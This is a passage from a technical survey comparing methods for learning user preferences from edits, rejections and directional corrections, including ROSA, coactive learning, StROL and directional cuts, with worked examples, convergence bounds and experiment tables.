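The assumption about γ excludes many of the users described earlier. A user who prefers 300 words but closes only a fifth of the gap with each edit turns a 200-word draft into 220 words. She never reaches 300 in a single edit, so γ is zero and this theorem does not cover her, although the Robbins-Monro theorem does. The assumption also excludes users who leave some imperfect drafts unedited. It is even stricter for complete texts, because the best response is one exact wording and the user must have a real chance of producing it from any draft.

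The balance equation can also exclude an unusually reliable user. Someone who always turns 200-word drafts into 300-word ones and never does the reverse violates it unless π* never writes 200 words. But π* gives some probability to everything the original model might write, because Misra and colleagues define it as proportional to

π_ref(y) e^(−c(y)/β),

which is the best policy under standard RLHF if the original model is π_ref and the reward is −c(y), the negative of the expected edit distance. The "optimal" policy thus combines the original model's habits with the user's editing effort. It isn't a target defined apart from her corrections.

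Another difficulty with this definition is that the left side of the balance equation depends only on the user, while the right side also depends on the original model. If the designer starts from a model that writes more short summaries, the right side changes even though the user does not. With two lengths, a different β can restore the balance, but with many possible responses, generally no single β will.

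Misra and colleagues defend the equation as a smooth description of behaviour, comparable to the usual formula for how people choose between two responses. They also prove that the equation implies this formula when the two responses are a draft and its edited version. An agent can therefore use direct preference optimization to learn that the edited version is better than the draft, without treating it as ideal. The error bound for this method doesn't depend on γ, but the data must cover the alternatives well enough.

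They tested these methods with language models acting as users. A "strong" user edited each draft to meet the whole preference, and a "weak" user applied a random part of it. The agents trained on 20,000 summaries or 10,000 emails, and the strong user then edited 200 of their responses. The table gives the average edit distance divided by the length of the response, so lower is better.

| Training method | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
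|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitate the edited versions | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Prefer edited versions to drafts | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Do both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choose among the three trained policies during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

For summaries, imitation helped greatly when the edits were thorough and barely when they were partial, as the theory predicts. But preference learning from the strong user's edits made summaries worse than no training, even though its guarantee doesn't depend on how thorough the edits are. Models trained this way tended to repeat text, and the researchers had to trim their outputs. These experiments don't test the √T guarantee, because none of the agents used the algorithm with epochs.

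### What a rejection rules out

*Test-Time Policy Adaptation for Enhanced Multi-Turn Interactions with LLMs* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes ROSA, a method that changes a small part of a model's weights during a conversation. When the user rejects a response, ROSA computes a target policy by multiplying that response's probability by e^(−1/β) and rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1. It then makes one update to the weights towards this target. The process stops when the user accepts a response.

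Wei and colleagues prove that each reliable rejection reduces the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the target policy from the user's policy π_user by at least Cp, where p is the probability the model gave the rejected response and C = 1 − e^(−1/β). The rejection raises the probability of every other response by the factor 1/(1 − Cp). Since π_user never produces the rejected response, the divergence falls by −ln(1 − Cp), which is at least Cp.

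Suppose an agent writes 200 words with probability 0.6, 250 with 0.3 and 300 with 0.1, and the user accepts only 300. Let C be 0.5. When she rejects a 200-word draft, the three probabilities become 0.43, 0.43 and 0.14, and the divergence falls from 2.30 to 1.95. But it would fall by the same amount for a user who accepts only 250 words. The agent is still three times as likely to write 250 words as 300, because the rejection doesn't favour either.

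The theorem's only assumption about the user's policy is therefore that it excludes the rejected response. Wei and colleagues say in the abstract that ROSA is guaranteed to converge to the user's preference, but in their discussion of the theory they claim only progress towards the set of acceptable responses. They say that convergence to a particular distribution within that set needs further conditions.

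The theorem also assumes an exact update, which would make learning from whole texts impractically slow. A 300-word summary has about 400 tokens. If the model assigns each token a probability of 0.8, the summary's probability is about 10^(−39), and the guaranteed improvement from rejecting it is even smaller. An exact update leaves the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged, so the agent could keep offering the same short summary with one word changed.

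ROSA can learn faster than this because it doesn't make the exact update. It calculates a change in the weights that should give the rejected response its new probability, but this change also affects other responses that depend on the same weights. It may make similar bad responses less likely, but it may also do this to good ones. A further theorem adds two error terms for the approximation and guarantees progress only if the improvement exceeds both.

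If she rejects an acceptable draft by mistake, the divergence rises. In the example, wrongly rejecting a 300-word draft at the start would raise it by 0.64, while correctly rejecting a 200-word draft lowers it by 0.36. The mistake isn't permanent, because later rejections of other lengths make 300 words more likely again.

In the main experiments, the models had up to ten attempts at each problem and stopped at a verified correct answer. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B solved 47 per cent with written feedback alone and between 63 and 65 per cent when ROSA also updated the model's weights. Such problems suit the theorem because a program can check the answers, whereas a user who rejects a summary may be less reliable.

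### Cutting away possible preferences

If an agent knows that the user wants between 100 and 600 words, it can find her target by halving the range. It writes 350 words, she clicks "shorter", and it discards every length above 350. It then writes 225 words, she clicks "longer", and it discards every length below 225. After six correct clicks, only lengths between 295 and 303 words remain. The agent needs no step size, because the midpoint of the remaining range sets the length of the next draft. The agent with shrinking steps needed at least 83 clicks to get from 200 to 300 words.

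*Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (Jin, Murphey and colleagues, 2020) extends this idea to robots with several unknown weights. The robot plans the motion that minimizes a weighted sum of features, and a person pushes it in a better direction. The method doesn't depend on the size of the push. It assumes only that a small push in that direction would reduce the cost according to the person's true weights. This assumption is a form of the pointing condition, applied to the robot's motion instead of its weights.

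The robot starts with a box of candidate weights. It takes the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside as its guess and plans the best motion for that guess. After the push, it calculates which weights would make the push an improvement and discards the rest. The boundary between the kept and discarded weights passes through the current guess, because the planned motion is optimal under that guess and no small push could improve it. A cut through this centre removes at least 1/r of the remaining volume, where r is the number of weights.

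If each weight initially lies between −R and R, the volume shrinks to that of a box with sides of 2ε after at most

r ln(R/ε) / (−ln(1 − 1/r))

corrections. For a simulated pendulum with four weights, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, this is 55. Unlike the Robbins-Monro theorem, the result gives a number of corrections in advance.

A small volume doesn't guarantee an accurate guess, though. With two weights and ε = 0.1, the final area is 0.04, which could be a strip 5 units long and 0.008 wide. The centre of that strip could be 2.5 units from the true weights. In Jin and colleagues' simulations, the weights did approach their true values. In their later experiments, the robot's motion often became correct before the weights did.

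A single wrong direction has lasting consequences because the algorithm never restores discarded weights. If the summary user accidentally clicks "shorter" on the 225-word draft, the agent excludes every length above 225. She then clicks "longer" on every draft, but the lengths go from 163 to 194 to 209 words and only approach 225. An agent with Robbins-Monro step sizes could still recover, but the designer of the cutting method would have to notice the long run of identical clicks and reopen the range.

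Jin and colleagues allow for noise by averaging several corrections before each cut. Their assumption then applies to the expected correction, but a finite average can still point the wrong way, especially near the target. If the length a user wants varies by 30 words around 300, she clicks "longer" on 57 per cent of 295-word drafts. The majority of nine clicks would be wrong about a third of the time. Reducing that to 5 per cent would take about 150 clicks for a single cut. The method needs no step size, but the designer still has to choose how many corrections to average.

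Jin and colleagues also compared their method with updates that depend on the size of a correction. In the pendulum simulation, a program gave corrections of a fixed size in the right direction. With corrections of size 0.00125, the size-based method approached the desired motion, but its errors rose sharply after about 30 corrections. The errors did not rise sharply when the size was 0.001. Jin and colleagues suggest that the larger corrections overshot near the target.

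This shows a weakness of corrections whose size stays fixed while the error shrinks. But the size-based method used a constant learning rate, and steps that shrank over time would have damped the overshoot. The timing of the corrections was also drawn separately for each size, so chance may explain part of the difference. Even when the motion became correct, the size-based method's learned weights differed from the true ones, probably because several sets of weights produce the same motion.

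### Learning rules designed for expected mistakes

Another approach changes the learning rule so that it tolerates particular mistakes. *StROL* (Mehta, Meng and colleagues, 2023) treats a robot's learning rule as a dynamical system, much as the differential-equation method does, with the person's true preference as a rest point. It then modifies the rule to converge to that point for a wider range of human inputs, including noisy and biased ones. In simulations and a user study, the modified rule gave more accurate estimates and lower regret than the comparison methods.

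For the summary agent, this could mean enlarging the target's basin of attraction. The user who edits locally wants 300 words but turns drafts of under 220 words into 150-word abstracts. A designer who expects this habit can have the agent respond to such cuts by lengthening its next draft, so that drafts that start at 200 words can reach 300.

But the same rule would fail a user who really wants 150 words, because the agent would lengthen its drafts whenever she shortened them. The modified rule applies the designer's prior belief about which of the two users is more likely. This can help if the belief is well founded, but it doesn't solve the identification problem.

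### Edits that only have to improve the draft

Pannaga Shivaswamy and Thorsten Joachims introduced *coactive learning* in 2012 for users who improve an output without making it ideal. They assume that a response's value to the user is w*·φ(y), where φ(y) is a list of its features and w* holds her unknown weights. In round t, the agent presents the response y(t) that is best under its current weights w(t), and she returns ȳ(t). The agent then updates its weights by

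w(t+1) = w(t) + φ(ȳ(t)) − φ(y(t)).

The assumption about the user is that each edit makes up at least a share α of the shortfall, except for a *slack* ξ(t). The slack is the amount by which an edit falls below that standard. No feature list may be longer than R, measured as a vector. The average regret after T rounds is then at most

(1/(αT)) Σ ξ(t) + 2R‖w*‖ / (α√T).

If there is no slack, the average regret tends to zero. Since y(t) was the best response under the agent's weights, the edited version can't score higher under them, which limits the length of the weight vector to 2R√T. Every improvement also moves the weights in the direction of w*, so the total improvement is at most 2R‖w*‖√T. Dividing this by α bounds the total regret.

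The update's step size does not shrink, but the weights can grow over time. An update of the same size then changes their direction less, and this direction determines the agent's choice.

Suppose the summary user's loss is the squared difference between the draft's length and 300 words. If she closes a fifth of the gap with each edit, she turns a 200-word draft into one of 220 words, which reduces the loss from 10,000 to 6,400. Every edit removes 36 per cent of the loss, so α is 0.36 and the slack is zero. Coactive learning's guarantee applies to her even though her edits never reach the target.

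The user with the misleading word counter always edits to 270 words, which leaves a loss of 900. With α = 1, her slack is 900 in every round, so the bound allows the average loss to stay at 900. That corresponds to an error of 30 words, the same as that of an agent that settles at 270. For the user who edits to 300 only when the error exceeds 40 words, the slack is at most 1,600, so the bound allows a lasting error of 40 words.

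This treatment of inconsistent feedback is more informative than a theorem that excludes such feedback, since the bound shows how much harm the mistakes can do. But the designer can't calculate the slack from the edits alone, because it depends on what the user wants.

A bound on regret also doesn't establish that the agent has learned the user's weights, as Jin and colleagues point out about a robot method based on coactive learning. Different weights can lead to equally good outputs. This may not matter for an agent that only has to produce good summaries, but it could matter if someone uses the weights to predict what the user would want in a new situation.

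Aaron Tucker, Joachims and others applied coactive learning to language models in 2024. Their algorithm, CoRLL, assumes that a user's edited text is better than the model's draft but not necessarily perfect. This assumption fits real edits better than treating each edited text as the target, but CoRLL still treats a hurried cut as an improvement even when the cut makes a summary worse.

The table compares the assumptions and guarantees.

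| Method | Assumption about the person | Guarantee | If the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIPHER | A preference that words can describe drives her edits in each context | None proved; less editing in experiments | The agent can store a wrong description and reuse it for similar documents |
| Imitating edits in epochs | Her edits satisfy the balance equation, and any draft may become the best response in one edit | Regret grows like √T, apart from logarithmic factors | Repeated editing may lead elsewhere, or stop at drafts she leaves alone |
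| ROSA | She rejects only unacceptable responses | Each exact update moves the policy closer to the acceptable responses | A wrong rejection moves it away, but later ones can reverse this |
| Directional cuts | Her average push would reduce her true cost | The volume of possible weights shrinks by at least a fixed share each time | One wrong cut can exclude her true weights permanently |
| StROL | Her mistakes are of the kinds the designer expected | The learning rule converges for a wider range of inputs | The agent may "correct" edits that were right |
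| Coactive learning | Each edit makes up a minimum share of the shortfall, apart from slack | Average regret is limited by the average slack and a term that shrinks like 1/√T | The slack grows, and so does the lasting error the bound permits |
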